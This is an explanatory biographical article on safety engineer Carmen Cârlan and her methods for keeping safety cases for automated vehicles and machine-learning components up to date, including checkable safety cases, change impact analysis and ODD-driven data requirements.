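# Carmen Cârlan and dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

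## Safety cases and Cârlan's career in safety engineering

Carmen Cârlan (also spelled Carlan) is a safety engineer and computer scientist who works on safety cases, the structured arguments with which a manufacturer justifies putting a hazardous system into use. An argument that was correct when an assessor approved it can become false when engineers change the system, when its surroundings change or when new evidence comes in. For about a decade, Cârlan developed methods for detecting such errors in safety cases for vehicles and other embedded systems. She is also the lead author of *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024/25 proposal on safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

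### What a safety case contains

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) uses the definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper traces the practice to the British chemical industry, where by 1989 rules on major accident hazards required companies to write a report, called a safety case, about the risks of a site. A safety case has claims about the system, evidence such as test results and inspections, and a rationale that connects the two. Engineers split each claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with a piece of evidence.

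Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle around its campus, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. The top claim is that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on that route under those conditions. Two sub-claims support it:

- The shuttle detects a pedestrian in its path early enough to stop. The evidence is a track test in which the sensors first picked out a test dummy at 12 metres, together with braking measurements that put the stopping distance at about 8 metres.
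- If the main computer fails, a separate circuit brings the shuttle to a halt. The evidence is a report of tests in which engineers cut the computer's power and the brakes came on every time.

Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a graph read from the top down. The top claim, called a goal, sits in a rectangle. A rounded box beside it gives the context, here the route, the speed limit and the weather. Below the goal, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which is the reasoning that connects the claim to its sub-claims, here "argue over each way in which the shuttle could hit someone". Arrows run from the strategy to the two sub-claims, also in rectangles, and from each sub-claim to a circle, called a solution, that refers to the evidence.

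In this example, the strategy is the part to check for flaws. Both test reports could be accurate and the top claim still wrong if nobody considered that a closing door might trap a passenger's arm. Wagner and Cârlan describe safety arguments as usually inductive, meaning that true premises give some grounds for the conclusion without proving it.

For an automated vehicle, the conditions in the context box are called the operational design domain (ODD). Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers use an ODD because a system's risks depend on its surroundings, and people care little whether it would do harm in a contrived situation it was never meant for. An ODD keeps the top claim small enough to defend, but also makes it conditional. In Wagner and Carlan's template, the top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in the ODD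 under consideration. If a shuttle's ODD excludes rain and public roads, the safety case supports no conclusion about its safety in those conditions.

### Three standards

Cârlan's work on vehicles draws mostly on three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, such as the failure of the shuttle's computer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle as a whole should cover, and much of it consists of prompts asking engineers whether they have considered particular issues.

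Under ISO 26262, engineers grade hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The grade depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how well the people involved could avert the harm. A higher grade requires more rigorous design and testing, so a test report that satisfies an assessor at ASIL B may be insufficient at ASIL D, even if nobody has found a mistake in it.

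The same standard treats the safety case as one of many safety work products, the documents and models produced during safety engineering, such as the hazard list, the requirements and the system design. The safety case draws its evidence from these other products, so an edit to any of them may undermine it. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) points out that even a small edit may affect a large part of the case.

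### Keeping the argument true

Now let the university raise the shuttle's speed limit to 30 km/h. If the brakes come on half a second after detection and slow the vehicle by 3 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 20 km/h this comes to about 8 metres, at 30 km/h to about 16. The sensors still pick out the dummy at 12 metres. Every line of the old test report remains accurate, and the claim it used to support is now false.

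Wagner and Cârlan call an argument valid if its premises, supposing they are true, give enough confidence in the conclusion. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The shuttle's argument is still valid but no longer sound. This can happen even if no engineer changes the vehicle. If a nursery school opens next to the route, small children will start to cross it, but the track test used an adult-sized dummy. Wagner and Cârlan warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives people a false sense of safety. That is arguably worse than having no argument, since an operator without one at least knows that something is missing.

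ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both call for maintaining a safety case in two steps. The first, change impact analysis, finds the parts of the case that a change may have made invalid. The second updates the case accordingly.

For the first step, Cârlan and her co-authors build on Kelly and McDermid's much older paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which already describes the safety case as a "living argument" that should always portray the system correctly. Kelly and McDermid thought that engineers maintained safety cases badly because the conventional structure made it hard to see the separate elements and how they depended on each other. GSN makes these dependencies explicit, so an engineer can follow them. A change affects some elements directly and others only through a ripple effect, as doubt about one claim spreads to the claims that rest on it. The new speed limit directly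 affects the context box and the sub-claim about pedestrians, and the doubt then spreads to the top claim.

Engineers tested the backup brakes at 20 km/h. They may well work at 30, but somebody has to check. This difference between a potential and an actual impact matters for automation, because software that only follows arrows will flag every element that might be affected, including many that are fine. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance*, a manual for a safety-case tool that Cârlan helped to build, describes this limitation. The tool computes the potential effect of a change, and a safety engineer then reviews each flagged element and decides whether it is actually affected.

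The second step requires engineering judgement. The university could fit longer-range sensors and repeat the track test, or keep the lower speed limit wherever people cross. It might also have to regrade some hazards, since a faster shuttle injures people more severely. A higher ASIL would require stronger evidence elsewhere in the case.

Standards require companies to do all this but don't say how. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed the research published from 2000 to 2020 and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches to automating at least part of the work. In industry, engineers were still doing it by hand, slowly and with errors. Fifteen of the approaches identified only the elements that a change affects directly, leaving engineers to trace the indirect effects. As far as the reviewers knew, none handled changes in assumptions about the operating environment, so if a nursery school opened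 next to a shuttle's route, a safety engineer would have had to recheck by hand everything that depended on the old assumption.

The review calls for some caution because two of its 26 approaches were Cârlan's own and its search stopped in December 2020. It also repeats an estimate that changing one line of code in an aircraft system costs about a million dollars and takes a year, but that figure comes from a software company's website and deserves little weight. The estimate does not affect the main finding, that the standards required upkeep for which industry had no settled technique.

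### From Munich to Edge Case Research

Cârlan came to safety cases while studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In an interview for fortiss' *Scientists in focus*, she says she started at fortiss, a Munich research institute, in 2010. According to The Org's *Carmen Carlan*, a third-party career profile, she first worked there on AutoFOCUS3, a tool for designing embedded software as models, and in 2013 also assisted the University of York with research on model-based safety cases. The earliest entry with a month in fortiss' *Scientific publications* is a May 2013 demonstration of safety cases inside AutoFOCUS3, by Cârlan, Sebastian Voss and Tim Kelly, whose maintenance method she later built on. Putting the safety argument in the same tool as the design makes it possible to compare the two automatically, and she kept returning to this approach.

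Cârlan graduated in 2015, according to her website, and was on the scientific staff of fortiss from that year until 2022, according to The Org. Her publications from this period show a gradual shift in focus. In 2016 she was writing about what counts as good evidence, for example when an engineer may rely on bounded model checking, a technique in which software searches a program's behaviour for errors up to a fixed number of steps. By 2017 she was writing about keeping safety arguments up to date, in a paper she wrote alone, "Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems".

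In 2020, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues proposed checkable safety cases, whose claims software can compare with the engineering models. *Checkable Safety Cases* presents them as a response to a problem in the car industry, where manufacturers were struggling to adopt agile development, with its frequent small changes, because safety work was manual, complex and expensive. Two of Cârlan's three co-authors worked in industry, at Continental and Siemens. The same year, she co-wrote her first paper on safety cases for systems with machine learning components.

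She did her doctoral research alongside this work. Alexander Pretschner supervised it at TUM, and Barbara Gallina of Mälardalen University in Sweden, a frequent co-author, was the second supervisor. In the fortiss interview, from about late 2021, Cârlan said she had recently done safety work on two autonomous driving systems and was using one as the running example in her dissertation. She hoped to apply her results later as a safety engineer for autonomous systems.

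Several online profiles, including her own website, are out of date and still describe her as a doctoral student. TUM's *Dissertations at the Chair for Software & Systems Engineering* lists her completed dissertation under 2025, with Pretschner, Gallina and Mario Trapp as the committee. The dissertation, *Checkable Safety Arguments*, presents a modelling framework that helps engineers keep a safety argument consistent with the documents and models they produce while developing the system. She had been working on versions of this problem since her student days.

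By the time she finished it, she had already moved into industry. In May 2024 she was both a system safety engineer and Director of Safety Products at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that helps developers of autonomous vehicles with safety assurance. As director, she oversaw products including a software platform called nLoop, templates for safety work products and the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. The framework is a template from which a developer can build its own safety case, including indicators for testing the claims once vehicles are on the road. She and Michael Wagner published its first nine levels of argument because they thought safety should be a condition for putting such vehicles on the road, not something companies compete on.

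The template is still in use. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) names the Open Autonomy Safety Case as a reference for assessing developers' arguments and reports applying the method to safety cases from several companies. Cârlan is not an author of that paper.

Her employer since 2025 is unclear. The Org still lists her as Director of Safety Products, but the same profile lists her doctorate as unfinished, so it is not a reliable source for her current job. No other public source establishes where she works.

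### The 2024 interview

Cârlan's clearest public statement of opinion is a short questionnaire, *60 Seconds with … Carmen Carlan*, published in The SCSC Newsletter in May 2024. She had recently joined the steering group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the professional community behind the newsletter. She wrote that she was proudest of having transferred part of her research to industry projects.

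Asked what should change in her field, Cârlan said she wanted AI experts and safety engineers to work more with each other and with people in security and ethics. She thought the field would soon need people who are expert in both AI and safety engineering, and she wanted German universities to offer more safety engineering courses. She added that companies should stop treating safety as an afterthought. Her research lends some support to that complaint, because a team that writes its safety case at the end of a project has no links between argument and design to follow when the design changes.

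Some of the exchange she asked for has since begun, at least in print. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for the company. When asked in 2024 what she would like to learn, Cârlan said she had to learn more about AI. The newsletter's closing question was whether AI is a positive revolution or "are we all doomed", and she replied, with a smiley, that we just need to wait and see.

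## Checking a safety argument automatically when a design changes

Engineers write the claims in a GSN graph as ordinary sentences. Software that only follows the arrows cannot interpret those sentences, so it cannot determine whether a change matters.

In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan and colleagues proposed making part of the argument machine-readable. Engineers give each recurring kind of claim a fixed type and link each such claim to the item it describes in the engineering models. Whenever someone edits that item, software checks whether the claim still agrees with it. The rest of the safety case can stay in free text, which people still review by hand.

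### Typed claims

The proposal starts from a mathematical description of GSN that Denney and Pai published in 2013. A safety case, or a fragment of one, is a tuple

S = ⟨N, l, t, →⟩

where N is the set of nodes. The function l gives each node a type: goal (g), strategy (s), evidence (e), assumption (a), justification (j) or context (c). The function t gives the node's contents, such as the wording of a claim, and → is the set of connections. For the campus shuttle, N has seven members (the top claim, its context, the strategy, two sub-claims and two test reports) and → has six.

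A few rules restrict the shape of the graph. Connections may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. Every root is a goal, and only goals and strategies have outgoing connections. A goal connects to its sub-goals only through a strategy, and a strategy cannot connect to another strategy or directly to evidence. Because a node may contain any sentence, a graph full of nonsense can satisfy all of these rules.

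Cârlan and her co-authors therefore added more specific types of node. A requirementSatisfactionGoal is always a claim that the system satisfies one safety requirement. An argumentOverRequirementsStrategy is always an argument that the system meets a higher-level requirement because it meets every requirement derived from that one. Each node also has an attribute, called its association, which holds a link to an engineering model. The goal links to a single requirement, and the strategy links to a list of them. Each requirement also has a fixed structure, with an identifier, a text, an author, an ASIL, and traces to the hazards or higher-level requirements it comes from.

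This is enough to state exactly when an argument over requirements is complete. If str is a strategy of this type and reqList is the list to which it links, then

∀ req ∈ reqList ∃ g ∈ N : l(g) = requirementSatisfactionGoal ∧ str → g ∧ g.association = req

Every requirement in the list (req) needs its own claim (g), directly below the strategy, that the system satisfies it. If an engineer adds a requirement and nobody adds the claim, the software issues a warning. A similar rule covers the hazard list.

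### A system for driving through intersections

The paper's example is a driver-assistance system that takes a car through urban intersections. The driver activates it by choosing an exit, and the system then steers and controls the speed until it hands the car back on the other side. One of its safety goals, SG02, includes detecting vulnerable road users and the layout of the road. SG02 has the highest grade, ASIL D. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement among sufficiently independent components with lower grades, a method called ASIL decomposition. This design shares the work among lidar, radar and cameras, so no single sensor has to reach ASIL D.

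By 2020, the authors had automated checks for five kinds of edit. The intersection system provides an example of each:

- Deleting an item. Engineers remove requirement FSR02.3, on detecting potholes and small objects that could upset the car if it drove over them, because detecting them hinders the system's performance. The claim about FSR02.3 now links to nothing, and the software reports a broken link.
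- Adding an item. After choosing cameras for short-range sensing, the engineers add requirement FSR02.12. No claim covers it, so the completeness rule fails.
- Changing a trace. Requirement FSR01.1 appears in the list under SG02 but has no trace to SG02. Satisfying it does nothing for that goal, so it does not belong in that part of the argument.
- Changing an ASIL. One requirement has a grade that, combined with the grades of the others, breaks the rules for decomposing ASIL D.
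- Changing a requirement's text or the design. Someone replaces "medium range zone" with "long range zone" in a sensing requirement. The two zones need different sensing capabilities, so the old verification result becomes outdated and the verification has to run again.

The pothole example also shows a weakness in the automatic check. The warning about FSR02.3 is correct, but an engineer can clear it by deleting the leftover claim. The safety case then matches the requirements, but the car no longer has to detect potholes, and somebody still has to decide whether that is safe.

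Other checks were still only planned, including the one the university would need most for its shuttle. The paper lists the validity of assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) among its general criteria for consistency, but comparing a safety case with a model of the ODD was not yet automated. The other plans were to check arguments against organisational changes and to find out which edits leave existing verification results intact.

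### FASTEN.Safe

*FASTEN.Safe* (Cârlan and Ratiu, 2020) describes the open-source research tool that runs the checks. The tool extends FASTEN, an environment in which engineers can model hazards, requirements, system designs and safety cases together. Some checks concern only the argument's structure. For instance, only claims about hazards can appear beneath a strategy that argues over hazards. Other checks compare the argument with the engineering models, as in the intersection example.

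The most ambitious checks use outside verification software to test a claim itself. Cârlan and Ratiu demonstrate this on an airbag that must inflate only after a collision. The design has a sensor, a communication link and a controller, and each has a contract, which states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. From the safety case, an engineer can start NuSMV, a program that searches a design model's possible behaviour for violations. The argument needs three results:

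- the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole airbag system;
- the parts are compatible with each other;
- each part's design fulfils its own contract.

Each result then appears in the safety case beside the claim it supports, and the tool marks the result as outdated if someone edits the claim or the model.

Safety engineers tried the tool in automotive projects. Cârlan and Ratiu report that the engineers liked getting immediate feedback when the argument no longer matched the design, and being able to start a verification from the safety case. Cârlan and Ratiu call this experience preliminary and give no figures for users, errors found or time saved. Cârlan and colleagues also applied the method to a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive in formation, and updated its safety case after adding a hazard, deleting a safety goal and modifying requirements. According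 to *Fasten*, fortiss' page on the wider environment, the environment's functions range from ones validated in a laboratory to ones demonstrated in conditions relevant to industry, but neither these tests nor the earlier trials amount to routine use by a manufacturer.

### False alarms and missed changes

Cârlan and her co-authors argue for their method mainly on the grounds of its precision. They compare it with MMINT-A, a tool from McMaster University and the University of Toronto that handles change much more conservatively.

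*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm behind MMINT-A. The algorithm takes the old design, the new design, a list of the differences and the links between the design and the safety case. It first identifies which other parts of the design the change could affect, then follows the links into the safety case and traces the effect along the GSN connections. It marks each node "revise" if its content refers to something that has changed, "recheck" if it may no longer hold, or "reuse" if the change does not affect it.

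The example is a car's power sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a redundant switch separately cuts power to the door's motor if the car is going too fast. When engineers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight nodes for revision and four for rechecking.

If the links are complete, the algorithm marks every affected node, but it also produces false positives, marking nodes that are fine. An example in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* shows how this happens with any method that follows the graph. A nuclear reactor's trip system must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests is 2.4 seconds. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, doubt spreads up the graph to the 5-second claim, even though the tests still support it by a wide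 margin. Kelly and McDermid deliberately made their method this pessimistic.

Dismissing harmless warnings takes engineers' time. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study in which engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year assessing the impact of changes, and information overload was their second most common complaint. An engineer who gets a dozen harmless warnings after every small edit may also stop reading them carefully.

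Cârlan and colleagues criticize MMINT-A for marking a claim for revision after any change to the item it links to. Their own checks respond only to particular changes that affect particular types of claim. The warnings are also more specific, so an engineer who sees that an ASIL decomposition has failed knows to reconsider the grades. They conclude that their method identifies only elements that a change has actually affected.

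The rule for verification evidence is too strong as they state it, because any edit to a requirement's text makes the result outdated, which would include correcting a spelling mistake. They acknowledge this by planning to find out which edits need no new verification.

A precise method can also miss changes that matter. Suppose a claim about the sliding door reads "if the door is open and the speed is above 15 km/h, the system notifies the driver", and engineers add a third possible state, "stuck", to "open" and "closed". The change does not affect the claim, so a precise method can ignore it. But if the claim begins "if the door is not closed", the change matters, because a stuck door is not closed. Kokaly and colleagues propose that an expert record in advance which kinds of change each link is sensitive to. They acknowledge that their method is then guaranteed to miss nothing only if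 the expert is right.

The rules that Cârlan and her co-authors write for each type of claim carry the same risk. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, but a missed change leaves a false claim in the safety case. They address this by combining the methods, using MMINT-A's broader analysis wherever they have no rule for a change. This seems sensible, though it brings back some of the false alarms.

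Checkable safety cases have a clearer advantage when a change adds something to the design. The 2017 algorithm could only mark existing nodes in the argument, so it could not detect that a new component needed a new claim. The completeness rule finds such missing claims.

Neither group measured how well its method works with engineers on a real project. Kokaly and colleagues calculate that linking the design to individual terms in a claim, instead of to the whole claim, reduces the work caused by the sliding-door change from 48 units to 28, but they assume that a revision takes two units and a recheck one. Kokaly (2019), in *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, applies MMINT-A to a larger example, a lane-keeping system whose safety case has 100 nodes. She estimates the saving against an engineer who rechecks every node, which she calls a worst case, and she acknowledges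 that her links between the design and the argument are incomplete. The 2020 paper by Cârlan and her co-authors contains only the worked example, with no trial. Their claim of greater precision is plausible given how the two methods work, but nobody has tested it by counting false alarms.

### The 2021 literature review

The following year, Cârlan and colleagues compared their method with others in the field. They started from an earlier survey of safety-case tools, searched relevant conference proceedings by hand, ran keyword searches in six databases and then followed up references. One author searched and another reviewed the exclusions. This produced 65 papers, though the numbers they report for each stage add up to only about 50.

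They then rated the 26 approaches in these papers on six questions, such as whether an approach traces indirect effects and whether it has a working tool. Their table marks 17 as prone to false positives. Only two quantified the impact of a change. One worked only for hardware failure rates, and the other gave no details of how to do the calculation. The authors counted nine that gave no guidance on updating the safety case, though their table shows ten. The guidance in the others was often just to run the verification again, with no advice on what to do if the new result was bad.

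Checkable safety cases are the only approach in the table rated as having a working tool, tracing of indirect effects, guidance on updates and no false positives. The authors were rating their own work, and they based all the ratings on publications, some of which gave little information. They did mark down Cârlan's earlier tool in AutoFOCUS3 for false positives and a lack of guidance. But the rating of no false positives for checkable safety cases looks generous, because the method always treats a requirement's evidence as outdated when the requirement is reworded.

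Cârlan had already begun to work on the gap the review found in handling changed assumptions about a system's surroundings. Cârlan and Gallina (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, considered connected cars, which may start to cooperate with kinds of system that did not exist when engineers wrote the safety case. They extended existing argument patterns, which are reusable templates for common safety arguments, to refer to every work product of the safety process, so that an analysis can reach all of them. The extended patterns also state which properties of the surroundings engineers expect to change.

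The two authors used the patterns to build a safety case for a simplified airbag, but automating the analysis itself remained a longer-term goal. The patterns also depend on people anticipating what might change. A university that expected only the weather to vary would have had no reason to record the pedestrians' ages, so it would still be unprepared for the nursery school.

*Checkable Safety Cases* suggests that companies with frequent releases will have to permit only certain kinds of change, since a new operating context can undermine the whole argument. A company can decide not to extend its service to a new district, but it has less control over what other people build along the existing route.

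### What agreement with a model leaves out

All these checks compare one description of the system with another. Suppose the shuttle's requirements call for a detection range of 12 metres, the design model gives the sensors that range, and the safety case claims the requirement is met. If dirt on a lens cuts the real range to 7 metres, every check still passes, but the shuttle cannot stop in time. Finding the error requires data from the vehicle itself, which Cârlan later used in her work on live safety cases. The completeness rule is similarly limited because it covers only the hazards on the list. If nobody has thought of the risk that a door could trap a passenger's arm, the software will not flag the omission.

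A company also needs to have the models. According to the 2020 paper, many companies, especially those with older systems, keep their hazards and requirements as plain text. Existing models are often scattered across tools, some of which have no open interface. The company may also have to qualify the checking tool, which means showing that it can rely on the tool in safety work.

Much of the later research requires even more modelling. Annable and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems*, model a manufacturer's development and safety processes along with their results. They generate the safety argument from these models and use the links between the models to trace a change. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, study products sold in many versions. A product with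 n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions, too many to write a safety case for each, so they analyse the effect of a change on all versions at once.

The updating step is still only partly automatic. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), each doubtful claim has a label showing the estimated effort of replacing its evidence. Software reruns the easy checks, and people handle the difficult ones.

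Language models may make some of this modelling unnecessary. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) uses them to find which other requirements a changed requirement affects, which companies have traditionally done by manual inspection. Language models can also interpret free-text claims, which weakens the original reason for giving claims fixed types. With typed claims, however, an assessor can read the completeness rule and know exactly what a pass means.

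## Safety arguments for machine learning in automated driving

Cârlan's checkable safety cases compare claims with requirements and design models. Much of that material does not exist for components built with machine learning. Engineers programming a door to stay shut above 15 km/h can specify what it must do at every speed and check the code against that specification. To build a pedestrian detector, they train a neural network on labelled images without writing down how to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

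Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain why machine learning is a problem for the car industry's main safety standard. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have fully specified each component, so that they can trace its behaviour back through the design and requirements to the hazards. A machine-learned component has a training set instead of a full specification, but the set contains only some of the situations a car will meet, and the dangerous ones are often rare. A full specification of "pedestrian" may even be impossible, since people seem to define such categories partly by example. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, software can reject any pedestrian detection taller than that.

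A learned component makes some errors even when it works as intended, so a safety case has to argue about how often and in what circumstances it fails. Retraining on slightly different images may produce a network that works very differently internally, which makes it hard for engineers to reuse their earlier assessment.

### The 2020 pattern and AMLAS

In *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues responded to the lack of guidance in ISO 26262 with a reusable argument that a machine learning component correctly implements its safety requirements. They built the pattern into a wider method for generating automotive safety cases and tried it on a pedestrian-avoidance system.

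"Correctly implements" is an awkward phrase for a component without a full specification. The requirement to detect pedestrians is easy to state and to trace to a hazard, but no one can check a network against it line by line. Much of the support therefore has to come from how engineers chose the data, trained the network and tested it. Putzer and Wozniak, two of the pattern's authors, had described such a process earlier that year in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020). They treat AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, and give each type of AI its own "blueprint", a template for developing it. The blueprint for a network trained on labelled examples starts from the safety requirements and a required level of performance, and ends with a trained component and a confidence level, λ_AI, loosely modelled on the failure rate of a hardware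 part. Putzer and Wozniak left the method of calculating λ_AI to later papers, and without that number an assessor can see that the engineers followed a careful process but not how good the result is.

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has a very similar top claim, that the learned component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the work into six stages covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own GSN argument pattern and a list of required evidence.

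Their worked example is a detector for stop signs. Safety engineers first require it to find a sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres. They then turn this and two related requirements into a threshold on a standard accuracy score, and must justify that a detector above the threshold meets all three. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because the data has too few. For the final verification, they use images that the development team has never seen.

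Both methods start from safety requirements that someone else has derived for the whole vehicle. AMLAS states this assumption explicitly in the argument, so an assessor can challenge it. The 2020 pattern belongs to a method for cars, whereas engineers have also applied AMLAS in healthcare and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, is the closest case to Wozniak and Cârlan's example.

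The gap in the standards has narrowed since then. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, describes how to develop an assurance argument, and BSI (2025), the British standards body, worked through an example for object detection. The specification does not set safety requirements for AI components, so each manufacturer still has to derive its own.

### From driving conditions to data

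An earlier study by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, who later co-wrote with Cârlan, and colleagues shows how much a dataset depends on the ODD. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins et al., 2020) considers a self-driving car on British roads in daylight and variable weather. The car must detect people at a crossing from 50 metres away, miss each person in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

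The 50 metres is meant to allow a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. At the assumed braking rate, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, which leaves it roughly a second and a half to decide whether to brake.

Gauerhof and her co-authors derived 14 requirements for the data from these conditions, then checked a public collection of driving videos against them. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They showed no fog and nobody running or carrying an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians were much closer to the car than 50 metres.

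A network trained on this collection had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. People look smaller from further away, so the network did worst on the images that matter most for a requirement about distance. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five limit itself, because they had no system for evaluating detections over a sequence of frames.

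### Tracing a change in the ODD

A manufacturer that changes the ODD has to go through this chain again. Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, automate part of that work. They focus on arguments that a component's developers used sufficient data. Engineers have to revise these arguments repeatedly because safety work on automated driving keeps uncovering hazardous situations nobody had considered.

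The analysis starts from a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it may receive. It traces how the change affects other safety work products, such as datasets and performance requirements, and assesses the impact qualitatively and quantitatively. It then recommends how the safety engineer should handle these effects. The quantitative assessment addresses a weakness that Cârlan's 2021 review found in most earlier methods.

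The four authors built the method into FASTEN, the modelling environment that also hosts Cârlan's earlier checks, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for an automated driving system. This is evidence that engineers can apply the method to a realistic type of component. Measuring how reliably the method finds the affected items would require trials with changes whose consequences are already known.

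As an invented example, suppose the university wants to run its campus shuttle, so far limited to daylight, in the evening as well. The safety case includes the claim that the detector misses at most 3% of pedestrians. The test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 were filmed at night. The detector misses 2% of those filmed by day and 30% of those filmed at night. That makes 256 misses in total, or about 2.6%, so the claim appears to hold.

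If p is the share of pedestrians whom the shuttle meets after dark, the miss rate to expect in service is

m = (1 − p) · m_day + p · m_night

where m_day and m_night are the miss rates by day and at night. In the test set p is 2%. If the evening service raises it to a third, m comes to about 11%, and the claim is false even though neither the detector nor the test set has changed. Even the 11% is rough, because with only 200 night-time pedestrians the true miss rate at night could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 37%.

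A qualitative analysis would list the dataset, the test result and the 3% limit as items to reconsider. The limit may need a separate value for night. A quantitative analysis would show that the problem is too large to ignore. The university could then collect night images and retrain the detector, or run the shuttle only in daylight.

Retraining may make the network perform worse in daylight. Current practice would call for a full assessment and a new safety case, but *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* argues that the effort should be proportionate to the change. At the least, the university would have to repeat its daytime tests.

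### Finding evidence by its tags

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, start from the evidence. Simon Burton, a co-author of Cârlan's 2022 paper, also worked on this one. The paper's example is a driverless factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. The vehicle may have to move to a factory with narrower corridors or run at a different speed.

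Engineers express each piece of evidence or assumption as a measurable quantity or a logical formula and tag it with terms such as "braking distance". When something changes, they search a database for the relevant tags, and software can recheck whether each formula still holds.

One formula supports the claim that false alarms are only a nuisance. If the vehicle brakes for an object that does not exist, whatever is following must not run into it. Leaving out a condition about the other sensors, the formula is

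d(t) ≥ d_B ∧ FP(t) → ∀t′ ∈ [t, t + t_B] : d(t′) > 0

Here d(t) is the distance to the vehicle behind at time t, d_B is that vehicle's maximum braking distance, FP(t) means that the detector has raised a false alarm, and t_B is the time the factory vehicle needs to stop. If the vehicle behind keeps its distance, the gap never closes. If the factory buys heavier forklifts that take longer to stop, the stored value of d_B will be too small, and the engineer can find the formula by searching for "braking distance".

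Cheng and his co-authors sort changes by the work they require. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only update the stored values, though repeating some tests may still be wise in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence is no longer valid, they may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. A change in what the component does, such as from drawing boxes around objects to labelling every pixel, introduces new kinds of error, and engineers will probably have to rework the argument.

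Tags can cover any kind of evidence, including evidence unrelated to data, so this method applies more widely than Cârlan's. But it depends on someone choosing the right tags. If nobody tagged the shuttle's test results with "lighting", a search for that word would not find them. Cârlan's method covers fewer arguments but is designed for the relationship between inputs, datasets and performance requirements, so it seems the better starting point for a change to the ODD. A developer could use tags for the rest of the safety case. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes another automated analysis, which identifies the safety requirements that need attention when a developer expands or changes an ODD.

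### Looking for defects in the test data

All of these methods need test data that would expose a problem if there were one. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a way to collect it. They start from the idea in ordinary software testing that a good test is one likely to reveal a defect. For a learned component, they count as defects both errors in its output, such as a missed stop sign, and shortcomings in its data. A dataset has a defect if it misses a quality target, such as the number of combinations of weather and lighting it should cover.

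Engineers first choose a measure of data quality and identify the kinds of defect it can reveal. They apply it to the dataset and add new examples if the dataset misses the target. They then run the component on the new examples and keep the ones on which it does badly. They can repeat the process with another measure to look for other defects.

Sahu and Cârlan tried this on a detector for stop signs and on a network that marks railway track in images. Because their resources were limited, they altered existing images instead of collecting new ones. The stop-sign detector missed 3.3% of signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. It falsely detected a stop sign in about 26% of the images they altered to fool it.

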